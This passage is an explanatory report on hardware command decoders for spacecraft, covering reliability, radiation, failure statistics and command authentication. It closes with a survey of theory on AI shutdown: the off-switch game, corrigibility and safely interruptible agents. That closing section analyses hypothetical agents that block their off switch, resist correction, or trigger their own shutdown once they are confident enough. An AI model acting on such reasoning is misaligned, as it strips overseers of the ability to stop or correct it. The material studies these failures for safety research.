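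A fault in the MA28140 decoder chip is an example of a common cause. Dynex warns in its datasheet that the fault appears if designers select an external authentication circuit and set the authentication trailer to zero length. The pulse unit carries out its first commands correctly, then sends pseudo-random signals to its outputs. These continue despite any further commands until the chip is reset or its authentication setting is changed. Two decoders with the same wiring would both have this fault, and neither would show it until operators first used the pulse unit, possibly years after launch.

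A spare decoder can replace one that has stopped sending pulses, but it can't cancel pulses that a faulty decoder sends at random. Having two decoders also roughly doubles the chance that one will misfire, so the design needs a way to switch off the faulty unit.

### Parts that both decoders share

Two decoders may still depend on one antenna, one power supply or one relay. If the shared parts together have a 1% chance of failing, the whole path fails with a probability of

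1 − (1 − 0.0023) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

Perfect decoders would only bring this down to 1%. The money is better spent on separating the shared parts.

Two receivers with antennas on opposite sides of the spacecraft remove one source of failure, as SOHO's recovery showed. Cross-connections that let either receiver feed either decoder also help. If two receivers and two decoders each have an independent 2% chance of failing, two separate chains leave the spacecraft without commands in 0.16% of missions. Cross-connections reduce this to 0.08%, because a decoder can still be used when the receiver on its side fails. Each decoder also needs its own power feed, clock and settings memory, and each relay coil needs a separate driver circuit for each decoder. A stuck relay still blocks a command from either decoder unless a second relay can do the same job.

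Cross-connections are also shared hardware. In the MA28140's priority mode, a receiver that reports a signal but never delivers a valid start sequence can shut out the other receivers for about 84 seconds before the chip drops it. A fault on shared wiring can do permanent damage. *A Standardized 3U CubeSat Common Bus Architecture for Improving Mission Success* (Gayle, 2026) includes an interview with an engineer from FireFly, a small NASA satellite that studied gamma rays from lightning. A commercial temperature sensor failed and disabled a communications bus. The computer could no longer command the main instrument, and the mission ended early. A pulse unit with a separate wire for each function largely avoids this problem.

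Using two different designs is the main defence against a design error, but it adds complexity and development time. Engineers at TU Delft tried it on Delfi-n3Xt, a shoebox-sized satellite. Bouwmeester, Menicucci and Gill (2022), in *Improving CubeSat reliability*, recall that the non-identical backups were especially complex and slow to build. The team had little time left to test the circuits that switched between them, and some single points of failure remained.

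### How decoders stand up to radiation

Radiation may wear out both decoders of a pair at about the same time, because identical chips behind similar shielding absorb about the same dose. Single particles also cause upsets, which flip stored bits, and latch-ups, which create short circuits inside the chip that last until the power goes off.

Dynex guarantees the basic version of the MA28140 to a total dose of 100 kilorads and sells versions for 300 and 1,000 kilorads. It approves a batch of chips for a dose level by exposing samples to a cobalt-60 source and checking that all of them still work within specification. The datasheet lists fewer than 10⁻¹¹ upsets per bit per day under the worst cosmic-ray conditions and describes latch-up, a short circuit within the chip, as "not possible". The transistors sit on sapphire, an insulator, which removes the path the short circuit would take.

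ESA lists about 1,000 flip-flops, or one-bit memories, for its programmable model of this decoder. At the manufacturer's rated limit, that many bits would have one upset in about 270,000 years. This calculation leaves out the separate memory chip that holds received commands, which has 16 times as many bits and its own upset rate.

A published test gives firmer evidence about a newer chip technology. In September 2012, the spacecraft manufacturer Astrium exposed two prototypes of SCOC3, a chip that combines a processor with other spacecraft control functions, to heavy-ion beams in Finland (Astrium, 2013). At normal voltage and temperature, neither latched up at the highest level tested, 65 MeV·cm²/mg, a measure of the energy each ion deposits along its path. From the upsets observed, Astrium estimated that the whole chip would have 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ upsets per day in geostationary orbit, or one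 in almost 500 years, and one in about 6,900 years in low Earth orbit.

With error protection switched off, the processor's cache memories were more than 100 times as sensitive to upsets as its registers. The timers had so few upsets that the engineers could not fit a reliable curve. A command decoder is probably closer to the timers in sensitivity, since it holds little data. But Astrium did not test a decoder block separately, so the result supports the chip technology rather than any particular command path.

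The rest of the command path may tolerate less radiation than the decoder. EE World Online's *Rad-hard 32-channel driver/decoder targets satellite command, telemetry systems* describes a chip that supplies the current for command lines. It is rated for 100 kilorads at a high dose rate but only 50 at a low dose rate, as in orbit. Such a driver would limit the path to 50 kilorads even if the decoder were rated for 1,000.

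### Why a circuit is easier to test than a program

The MA28140's pulse unit has 256 outputs and eight pulse lengths, so it can receive only 2,048 different instructions. Running all of them takes about 11 minutes. Engineers can also test the decoder with all 65,536 start patterns and all 2,016 possible one-bit and two-bit errors in the 63 protected bits of a codeblock.

Testers cannot check every internal state of the chip, because 1,000 flip-flops have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so they rely on the structure of the circuit. The part that finds and decodes messages has only three states and returns to searching after each message, so earlier activity rarely affects it. Faults can still be missed if nobody runs the right test. The endless-pulse fault occurs in one of the eight settings of three input pins, and sending one pulse command in each setting and checking the outputs would have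 exposed it. Dynex now strongly advises users to check the pulse unit in the modes they intend to use.

Flight software can fail in far more ways than a hardware decoder, and its earlier operation can affect whether it fails, as Spirit's deleted files showed. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026) describes what can happen after a particle corrupts an instruction or an address. The processor may reset, report an error, halt, or carry out a valid but wrong instruction and keep running. In the last case, it can jump to any point in the program, with whatever values its registers held at that moment. Williams considers it impractical to model or simulate the results because the registers could hold too many different values.

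A single hardware fault can also trigger an unintended action. A designer might place logic gates in series so that a pulse goes out only when several conditions are met. Williams points out that if a particle flips the output of the last gate, the earlier gates can't prevent the action. One remedy is to require two enabling signals, one high and one low, so that a single fault cannot produce both.

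### What the failure surveys contain

These calculations require failure rates from flight. Most of the openly available data concern small satellites, according to *SSPARE* (2024), a paper on space solar power. Many of these satellites are CubeSats, which are built from standard 10 cm cubes.

Bouwmeester and colleagues analysed 71 failures among 178 CubeSats, observed between May 2003 and December 2014. *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for AI-based fault recovery, still calls this database the most comprehensive, and puts the share of satellites working after two years at 48% to 65%. But the data are old. The yearly counts in nanosats.eu's *Nanosatellites launched* (2025) add up to 3,209 launches by the end of 2025, nearly nine in ten of them after the database ends.

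*Statistical analysis and modelling of small satellite reliability* (Xu, Brito and colleagues, 2023) covers a much larger sample of 4,567 satellites of up to 500 kg, launched between 1990 and 2022. It reports 149 failures, or 3%, compared with 40% in the CubeSat database. Heavier satellites and large commercial fleets may explain part of the gap, but missing reports probably explain much of it. Kulu (2024), in *CubeSats & Nanosatellites*, notes that operators rarely share detailed and timely mission status. In 2022 he had already counted 135 nanosatellites that nobody had ever heard from, almost as many as the failures Xu and colleagues found. By September 2024 his count had reached 176 out of 2,714.

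Failure rates also depend on how failure is defined. For small satellites launched from 2000 to 2016, NASA (2019) put total mission failures at 24.2%, partial failures at 11% and launch vehicle failures at 6.1%.

The surveys divide failures among subsystems as follows. The row for 2000–2012 comes from *Modeling CubeSat Storage Battery Discharge* (2025), which summarises an earlier analysis of failure reports. Gayle gives the same 27% figure for communications and attributes it to a survey of 100 CubeSats.

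| Source | Failures covered | Communications or command | Computer | Power | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gayle | 178 CubeSats, failures at the start of the mission | 15% | 16% | 28% | 33% |
| *Modeling CubeSat Storage Battery Discharge* | Failure reports, 2000–2012 | 27% | 6% | 14% | Not given |
| *SSPARE* | First 30 days after launch | 16% | Not given | 31.5% | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 149 failures among 4,567 satellites | A leading cause | Not given | A leading cause | 6% at one year, 22% at five |

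Power problems are prominent in every row, and no command path, including a hardware decoder, works without power. The communications figures combine transmitter failures, which leave commanding intact, with receiver failures, which end it.

None of these sources gives the share of failures caused by software. A software crash may be listed under "computer", under "communications" if the satellite simply stopped transmitting, or under "unknown". Bouwmeester and colleagues quote one team whose best guess was that a hardware reset, a software crash or both had overwritten the boot code. The database lists that loss under command and data handling. If the guess was right, the reset itself may have caused the failure.

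Xu and colleagues also compare satellites by technical standard, and report that those built to European standards were the most reliable for the first six years. This is poor evidence that the standards work, because they assigned the standard by country of registration. An Italian student satellite would count as European-standard even if its builders had not followed ECSS standards. One of their subsystem estimates also lies outside its own confidence interval.

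### Why the surveys can't count rescues

When a hardware-decoded command saves a spacecraft, the spacecraft normally returns to service, so it never appears in a list of failures. The surveys described here also don't separate results by type of command path. To measure the benefit, a researcher would need a list of every occasion on which flight software stopped responding, including routine ones, that recorded whether the spacecraft had a hardware command path, whether ground controllers used it and what happened next. Even then, a simple comparison of missions with and without the hardware path would mislead, because missions that can afford a separate decoder can usually afford better parts and more testing.

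Samples of this size are also too small to check the two-decoder calculation. Among 178 spacecraft with two decoders each, a 0.23% chance of losing both would produce an average of 0.4 such losses, and a 0.04% chance would produce 0.07, so the most likely count is zero at either probability.

### Recovery without a separate decoder

Many small satellites rely on automatic mechanisms instead. They differ mainly in what starts them, and that determines which faults they miss:

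| Mechanism | What starts it | Faults it suits | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Software stops restarting the timer | A hung program | A faulty program that still restarts the timer; a fault that returns after every reset |
| Command-loss timer | No valid command for a set period | A locked-up radio or a wrong setting | A timer that runs in the crashed software; a long wait |
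| Periodic power cycling | A clock | Hangs and latch-ups that nothing on board has detected | A fault in permanent memory |
| Read-only backup software | Start-up logic, another processor or the ground | Damaged or badly updated software | The same error in both copies; a failed memory device |
| Hardware-decoded command | A person on the ground | Any fault that a reset or a switch can clear | No power, no working receiver or a wrong diagnosis |

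A watchdog is the fastest of these, but it checks only whether the software restarts its timer. Software can fail badly and still restart the timer, as it did on Curiosity.

A command-loss timer covers some of these cases because it responds to a different sign of trouble. The period is hard to choose because a three-day limit could reset a healthy satellite after a long weekend without a ground station, while a 30-day limit could waste much of a short mission.

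Periodic power cycling requires no diagnosis, and cutting the power also clears latch-ups, which a reset signal cannot do. However, each cycle interrupts equipment that was usually working.

*Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a CubeSat that flew in 2025 and 2026 and combines several of these ideas. It trained an image-recognition model in space on a commercial computer in the payload, not on the main flight computer. The payload's storage drive holds two copies of critical operating system files and a snapshot of the file system as it was at launch. A separate radiation-tolerant microcontroller can trigger a return to that snapshot through a single wire.

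Before the flight, the team tested seven drives of four models in a proton beam. They expected the model they chose to hang about once every two years in this orbit, and a power cycle to fix it. They also estimated a 10% chance that the drive would fail permanently within two years. Such a failure would destroy the snapshot and both copies of the files, since all of them are on one drive.

Lupu and colleagues report no use of the snapshot, and two checks of the whole file system, six months apart, found no errors. These results are encouraging but a weak test, because the drive had been on for only about 45 hours in a year. If hangs happen only while the drive has power, the chance of seeing one in that time was about 1 in 400. The microcontroller also runs its own software, so the recovery is software-controlled even though it uses a wire.

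### The case for leaving the decoder out

Small-satellite teams have good reasons to rely on such mechanisms. *Development of an Open-Source Spacecraft Bus for the PULSE-A CubeSat* (Schulze-Kalt, Pitu and colleagues, 2025) describes a student-built satellite at the University of Chicago with a planned mass of 3.8 kg and a budget below $250,000. The design includes a separate watchdog processor and a payload computer that can take over from the main one. An analogue circuit controls the battery heater by default, so the batteries stay warm when the computer is off. The two computers are nearly identical, which saves work but makes a common-cause failure more likely.

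The CubeSats in the earlier survey also had short design lives, from one month to five years, so a decoder that would be worth including on a 15-year geostationary mission may never be used. A team that loses a cheap satellite can build another. If each satellite has a 55% chance of lasting two years, two independent ones give an 80% chance that at least one does. A replacement built after the first satellite is lost has a further advantage over an onboard spare, because its builders can correct the mistake that caused the failure.

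Bouwmeester and colleagues simulated CubeSats and found that testing subsystems better was a better use of a limited budget than duplicating them. This makes sense if most early failures come from immature designs, since a duplicate would have the same design flaws. They also cite interviews in which American developers discussed 27 anomalies and thought more ground testing could have prevented 19 of them.

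This argument is strong against duplicating everything, but weaker against a single reset circuit of the kind that LightSail 1 needed. Such a circuit is much smaller than a second computer and covers cases that automatic mechanisms miss. An automatic reset can loop, as Spirit's did, and it can't respond to a fault that its designers didn't design it to detect.

The reset circuit could compare the bits from the radio with one fixed pattern and cut the computer's power when they match, which doesn't require a full decoder. The pattern has to be long enough that random noise rarely matches it. A receiver that puts out random noise at 9,600 bits per second would match a 32-bit pattern about every five days, and a 64-bit pattern about once in 60 million years. The extra 32 bits add almost nothing to the cost. For a satellite without a full decoder, this is probably the cheapest way to let people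 on the ground order a restart, although anyone who recorded the pattern could send it too.

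## Protecting the path against misuse

Without further protection, a standard command decoder has the same weakness as a fixed reset pattern. It checks that a command arrived intact and names the right spacecraft, but not who sent it. Flight software can refuse an ordinary command, for instance because the spacecraft is in the wrong mode. A hardware-decoded command bypasses the software and these checks, so anyone who can send a valid one to the spacecraft can switch off a computer or a transmitter.

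SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, lists the malicious use of hardware commands as a separate technique. The technique covers more than hardware-decoded commands, since it includes low-level instructions that a processor passes on over the bus. An attacker could, for example, disable watchdogs, cut power or overdrive mechanisms, and the commands would look like normal use to an observer.

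One recommended defence is to know which commands exist. A manufacturer that reuses an older design may retain hardware and test commands that the new owner did not request and has never tested. The Aerospace Corporation wants owners to delete test commands not needed in flight, and to keep critical commands only for emergency access by people with restricted authority.

Other recommendations are poorly suited to a pulse unit. One is that the spacecraft should check preconditions before it accepts a hazardous command. Another is that a command with unrecoverable consequences should need two independent cryptographic approvals and leave an audit record. A circuit that turns two octets into a pulse cannot do any of this. SPARTA's *Secure Command Mode(s)* (2022) suggests accepting commands only at certain times or from certain ground station locations, but a spacecraft that has lost its clock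 or its software may be unable to apply these limits. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the decoder and from controlling who on the ground can use it.

### How a decoder recognises its operator

The usual method is authentication with a shared secret key. The ground calculates a short code from the key, the command and a counter, and appends it to the command. The decoder repeats the calculation and checks that the two codes match. Someone without the key cannot produce the right code for a new command, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse a recorded command because its counter value is out of date.

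The MA28140 decoder chip can do this without a processor. A shift register first compresses the command and counter into 60 bits, P₀ to P₅₉. Each bit that equals 1 selects a secret 48-bit number W from the key, and the chip adds up the selected numbers:

S = (P₀W₀ + P₁W₁ + … + P₅₉W₅₉) mod 2⁴⁸.

It drops the last eight bits of S, which leaves a 40-bit signature. If the signature matches, the chip compares the counter in the command with its own. At 50 kilobits per second, the chip's top speed with authentication, sending a reset command with every possible signature would take about 230 years.

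Dynex's chip lets designers choose how many addresses to protect, but protection always starts at address 0, which belongs to the pulse unit, and extends upwards. A mission can therefore authenticate pulse commands and leave nearly all ordinary ones open, but it cannot authenticate ordinary commands without also authenticating pulse commands.

*Spacecraft operations with a security aspect*, by Koller and Fischer, describes the Sentinels as the first ESA spacecraft to authenticate commands. The Sentinels are a series of Earth observation satellites. ESA planned the first launch for October 2013, 12 years after Dynex published its datasheet, so a lack of suitable circuits cannot explain the delay. The Sentinels use a newer method based on the AES cipher, with a 128-bit code.

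### Counters and blind commanding

If operators without telemetry send ten identical copies of a command, a decoder that checks a counter carries out the first one that arrives and rejects the others as replays. This would make even a toggle command safe to repeat. But SOHO's operators needed "charge regulator on" to work repeatedly for ten hours, because the regulator kept switching off. With authentication, each new execution would have needed a new counter value, and the operators could not see which commands had arrived.

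How much this matters depends on the rule for accepting a counter value. NASA's *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication* (2026), which its Goddard centre wrote for command links, has the most forgiving of these three:

| Counter value that the spacecraft accepts | Where | If the ground loses count |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the next one | MA28140 | Commands fail until the ground finds the right value |
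| Any within a sliding window | Sentinels | Commands fail if the ground's count has left the window |
| Any higher than the last | Goddard standard | The ground can skip ahead |

The MA28140 makes up for its strict rule with a separate recovery counter of only eight bits. An operator who has lost count can try all 256 values in about three hours at an emergency rate of 7.8125 bits per second. But the values repeat after 256 accepted commands, so an old recording then becomes valid again unless the key has changed.

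Emergency commands can also cause the spacecraft to reject ordinary ones. In NASA's example, the ground sends ten numbered frames and then a bypass frame, the type that skips the sequence check. The sixth frame is lost. The bypass frame moves the security counter to 11, so when the ground retransmits frames 6 to 10 with their old counter values, the spacecraft rejects them as replays. NASA's solution is to give a frame a new counter value each time it is sent.

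CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) reverses the order, partly so that operators can tell transmission errors from security failures. It accepts the retransmission problem and advises against mixing the two frame types on one virtual channel while numbered frames await acceptance.

### How authentication can lock out the operator

Koller and Fischer name bit flips in stored keys and failure of the authentication unit as the main onboard causes. With AES, one flipped key bit makes practically every code wrong. With the older method, a flipped bit in one of the secret numbers matters only when a command selects that number, so roughly half of all commands would still get through. Operators could easily blame the rejected commands on a poor radio link.

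People can cause a lockout too, by losing a key or loading the wrong one. The MA28140's key is 368 octets long and each command changes five of them, so replacing the whole key takes at least 74 commands. ECSS prohibits any telecommand whose execution permanently ends commanding, and a faulty key change would do that on a spacecraft with no other way to accept commands.

Authentication also adds equipment that has to work in an emergency. ESA's *AUIP* describes a reusable AES authentication circuit that uses 3,592 register cells on one programmable chip, compared with about 1,000 flip-flops for ESA's model of the MA28140. NASA estimates that security and error correction also increase the size of a hardware command from 18 bytes to 64. At 7.8125 bits per second, transmission time rises from 18 seconds to 66, which matters if the spacecraft is tumbling and its antenna faces Earth only briefly.

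### Ways back in

A fixed emergency key lets operators command a spacecraft even if radiation corrupts the working key. The MA28140 keeps one in read-only memory for start-up and recovery, and uses a changeable key for normal operations. The Sentinels have permanent master keys, one of them for recovery commands. They also have two security units that work independently and store their keys separately, so operators can still send commands if one unit fails.

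Nobody can replace a permanent key after launch, and if it leaks, anyone who has it can use the recovery path. The Sentinel team therefore generates and stores its keys on a locked machine with no network connection. ESA's authentication circuit has room for 1,024 master keys, so a mission that uses it can retire a leaked one.

A clear mode lets the spacecraft accept commands without authentication. Operators on the ground can select it in advance, or the spacecraft can enter it automatically after a long period without valid commands. It works even if every key is lost, and it keeps emergency commands short. But a timer cannot distinguish a lost key from jamming, so an adversary who can block valid commands for long enough could also disable authentication.

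Security specialists disagree about whether a spacecraft should be able to bypass its security features for recovery. SPARTA advises against any operational mode that lets someone bypass command authentication, including recovery and contingency modes. Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026), in *SatBleed*, a study of satellite radio security, accept that a watchdog timer could switch off security features in a controlled way after a loss of access. Operators could then decide whether to retire the satellite or keep using it despite the risk.

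NASA's position is closer to SPARTA's. Goddard "frowns on" clear modes in flight, and if the main command link is encrypted, any backup link must at least authenticate commands. Sending unauthenticated commands requires an emergency waiver with a plan for restoring protection. A waiver helps little unless the designers built in a clear mode before launch. In an emergency, several missions that lack a clear mode use a default key instead.

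The third option is to authenticate ordinary commands but not those for the pulse unit. CCSDS allows this, since clear and secure channels can share a radio link. This option keeps the last-resort path simple but leaves some of the most powerful commands unprotected.

CCSDS itself makes a smaller exception for the instructions that reset the frame sequence check, which it leaves unprotected because the spacecraft runs that check before it applies security. An attacker could use these instructions to disrupt ordinary commanding for a while. CCSDS accepts this risk because the rightful operator can reset the check again. The same reasoning would justify accepting the risk of a single unwanted processor reset, but hardly the risk of an attacker sending a "transmitter off" command at every opportunity.

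### What the standards ask for

European missions can choose among these designs. The 2025 ECSS operability standard requires security "commensurate with the mission needs" and mentions authentication only as one possible measure. A note recommends using the CCSDS protocol in its basic mode to authenticate telecommands, together with the companion procedures that cover key management. Since this is only a note, a mission could leave its pulse commands unauthenticated and still comply.

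The requirements for access are firmer. Operators must keep the ability to send commands under external influences that the mission has specified, and must regain it after every specified configuration change, presumably including a change of key. ECSS concedes that no design can cope with someone deliberately swamping the uplink. CCSDS leaves jamming to other measures, such as spreading the signal over a wide band of frequencies. It also warns that encryption without authentication can give a false sense of security, because it hides a command's content without stopping someone from altering it.

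### A study of satellites in orbit

The best recent evidence on protection in practice covers small satellites. Planta and colleagues took apart or analysed radio modules from three suppliers, GomSpace, Endurosat and the Libre Space Foundation. All the modules they chose had some feature meant to block unauthorised commands, but they still listed 14 weaknesses.

None of the three systems clearly separated the data passing through the radio from management commands that bypass the main computer and act on the radio itself. Anyone able to inject traffic on the link might therefore be able to take control of the radio. On OPS-SAT, an ESA test satellite, the GomSpace radio accepted these management commands without authentication, and repairing the main computer's software would not have prevented this.

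The most serious flaw could expose a command-signing key held in GomSpace's ground equipment. To estimate how many missions it affected, the researchers examined public recordings of signals from 64 active satellite missions that apparently used the module. They judged 28 plausibly vulnerable. Twelve of these sent beacons without a signature that the ground equipment could enforce, and the other 16 frequently switched between settings.

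Planta and colleagues call 28 a lower bound because they left out missions with encrypted or compressed beacons. The bound holds only if their assumptions about firmware and ground equipment are right, since a mission with a different ground radio would not have the flaw. They tested modules in the laboratory and did not try to command any satellite. GomSpace and Endurosat acknowledged the weaknesses and plan to address them in their next generation of modules.

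These radios run firmware, so the results do not apply to a dedicated decoder like the MA28140. But they show that a command path that bypasses the main computer can remain open to attackers even on satellites whose operators have paid for protection.

### Lockout or intrusion

Operators who fear lockout can argue against authenticating these commands. SOHO, Galaxy 15, IMAGE and LightSail 1 all went silent because of faults or mistakes, not forged commands. Authentication adds keys and counters that can fail in the same emergency as the computer. An intruder needs a suitable transmitter and antenna, and has only a few minutes per pass to reach a satellite in low orbit. Losing a key can end the mission, which is worse than the day of work an unwanted reset may waste.

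Security engineers can answer that an intruder, unlike a fault, intends harm. An intruder who finds a reset command that needs no authentication can send it on every pass, and a satellite that restarts several times a day may be useless. The rule that no single telecommand may permanently end commanding gives little protection against repeated resets. If many satellites carry identical modules, a weakness found in one also threatens the others. Operators can secure the path without making it fragile, because a permanent emergency key and a second security unit deal with most of the lockouts they fear.

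A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let q be the chance that authentication permanently locks out the operator, a the chance that someone would otherwise misuse the open path, and f the share of the mission's value that the misuse would destroy. If authentication prevents all such misuse, leaving the path open is better only when

q > a × f.

Suppose q is 0.1%. If misuse would reduce the mission's value by a tenth, the open path is better as long as the chance of misuse is below 1%. If an intruder could permanently disable the satellite, the limit falls to 0.1%. Nobody has published reliable values for q or a, so each mission team has to estimate them from its own circumstances.

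Orbit has the largest effect on a. Small satellites in low orbit often listen on VHF or UHF frequencies, for which transmitting equipment is comparatively cheap. A geostationary satellite is harder to reach but stays in view all day. Commanding a probe at Jupiter takes a very large antenna, which few organisations have, and every extra byte is slow to send over such a weak radio link. The case for an open emergency path is therefore strongest in deep space.

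A mission's value and likely adversaries can matter more than its orbit in deciding whether to authenticate recovery commands. The Sentinels are critical infrastructure for the European Union's Copernicus programme, and Koller and Fischer name command authentication as one of their main design drivers. Military satellites attract more capable opponents, and a satellite with thrusters could endanger others. For missions like these, an unauthenticated pulse unit is hard to justify when authenticated recovery is available. It is easier to justify on a student CubeSat with a short life and no thrusters, especially if the only unauthenticated command can do no more than restart the computer.

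## What theory says about switching off a system that has goals

Flight software can block its own shutdown by accident, as Spirit's did, but it has no goal that staying on would serve, and it does not look for other ways to stay on.

A system that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal might look for ways to avoid being switched off, because most goals are harder to reach after a shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits this argument to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-preservation as an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues only because it helps achieve another. Even without a survival instinct, a robot can't fetch coffee once it is off, so a plan that includes disabling the switch may score higher than one that leaves it alone.

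Theorists mostly study idealised agents that assign each outcome a number, its utility, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that such an agent "prefers" an option means only that the option has the higher number.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent of this kind would leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

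Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 | 4.6 |

Deferring to the human is best because the human tends to stop the robot when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a faultless human, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This advantage depends on the human's decision carrying information about the action. If the switch operated at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two choices.

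The last row is based on *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which allows for a human with a fixed chance of error. In the original model, the human errs mainly when little is at stake.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring to the same erring human is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting is worth 10, so the robot acts. Sometimes this is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong does the same calculation and also acts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its switch working only if it is uncertain.

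The robot can do better by bypassing the human even when it is not completely certain that the action is good. If it assigns probability p to the action being worth +10 and 1 − p to it being worth −20, then acting is worth 30p − 20, and deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 11p − 2. Acting is better once p exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. With a human who errs only 1% of the time, the threshold rises to about 99.5%.

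Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### What the result depends on

The proof assumes that the robot aims to maximize the human's utility, that waiting does not reduce that utility, and that the human knows what the action is worth. It covers a single decision in which the human's response is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

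In practice, a human often lacks facts that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

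| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user therefore benefits when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less often.

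Poor communication can have a similar effect. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that might book a hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. This gain disappears if the assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, because it would then expect the booking to be good for her even after hearing "no". Neth adds that agents with other decision rules, such as giving extra weight to the worst case, sometimes prefer not to receive information.

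An error in the goal itself is a more serious problem for an off-switch, since such errors are a main reason for having the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, not about whether the goal is right.

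Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of a similar case. An action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to the human, and there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the system value the −50 as +54. So in 5% of cases, the system ignores every order and causes a loss of 50. This adds 2.5 to the average loss, more than the human can gain in all the other cases together. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey a stop order, the human can achieve an average of +0.9.

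Carey therefore argues that shutdown should require only that something like one small verified module is correct, not the system's whole set of goals and beliefs. But when Carey gives the faulty system a way to avoid the situation in which the stop order works, the system takes it and the losses return.

### Corrigibility and the price of shutdown

Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no motive to look for such a route. They call a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems. For the simpler case of an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

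- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down after a press, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose that normal work is worth 10, that the programmers will press the button half the time, and that interfering with the button costs the agent 1:

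| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **7** | **9** | 3 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | **14** |

With a reward of 4, the agent does best by blocking the button, and with a reward of 15, by getting it pressed. The higher reward may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

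A reward of 10 works in this example only while normal work is worth 10. If good luck raises the value of the agent's work to 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and blocking it is worth 19.

Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" method continually adjusts the reward so that shutting down is always worth what the agent would expect from carrying on. The agent then won't give up any reward to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues show that their version of the method has another fault, because the agent also won't give up any reward to keep the button useful. An agent writing software for heavy machinery, for example, would not accept even a slight delay to make the machinery obey the shutdown command.

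The second fault is that the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed, because it plans as if nobody will press it. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10, even though the arm does not make heads any more likely.

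Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) answers with an agent design and proves, under stated conditions, that it meets six requirements of this kind. The agent's construction must also include some physical measures.

### What a learner infers from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied a different problem, which is that agents that learn by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions simply because interruptions reduce their reward.

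In one published example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. By switching the robot off to protect it from rain, the human has taught it to avoid the more important job.

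Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as part of the task. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it learns to act as would be best if it were never interrupted again. Some standard methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the best available action will follow, so a forced stop does not bias the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, even a forced one, so interruptions do affect what it learns. A small change to its update rule corrects this.

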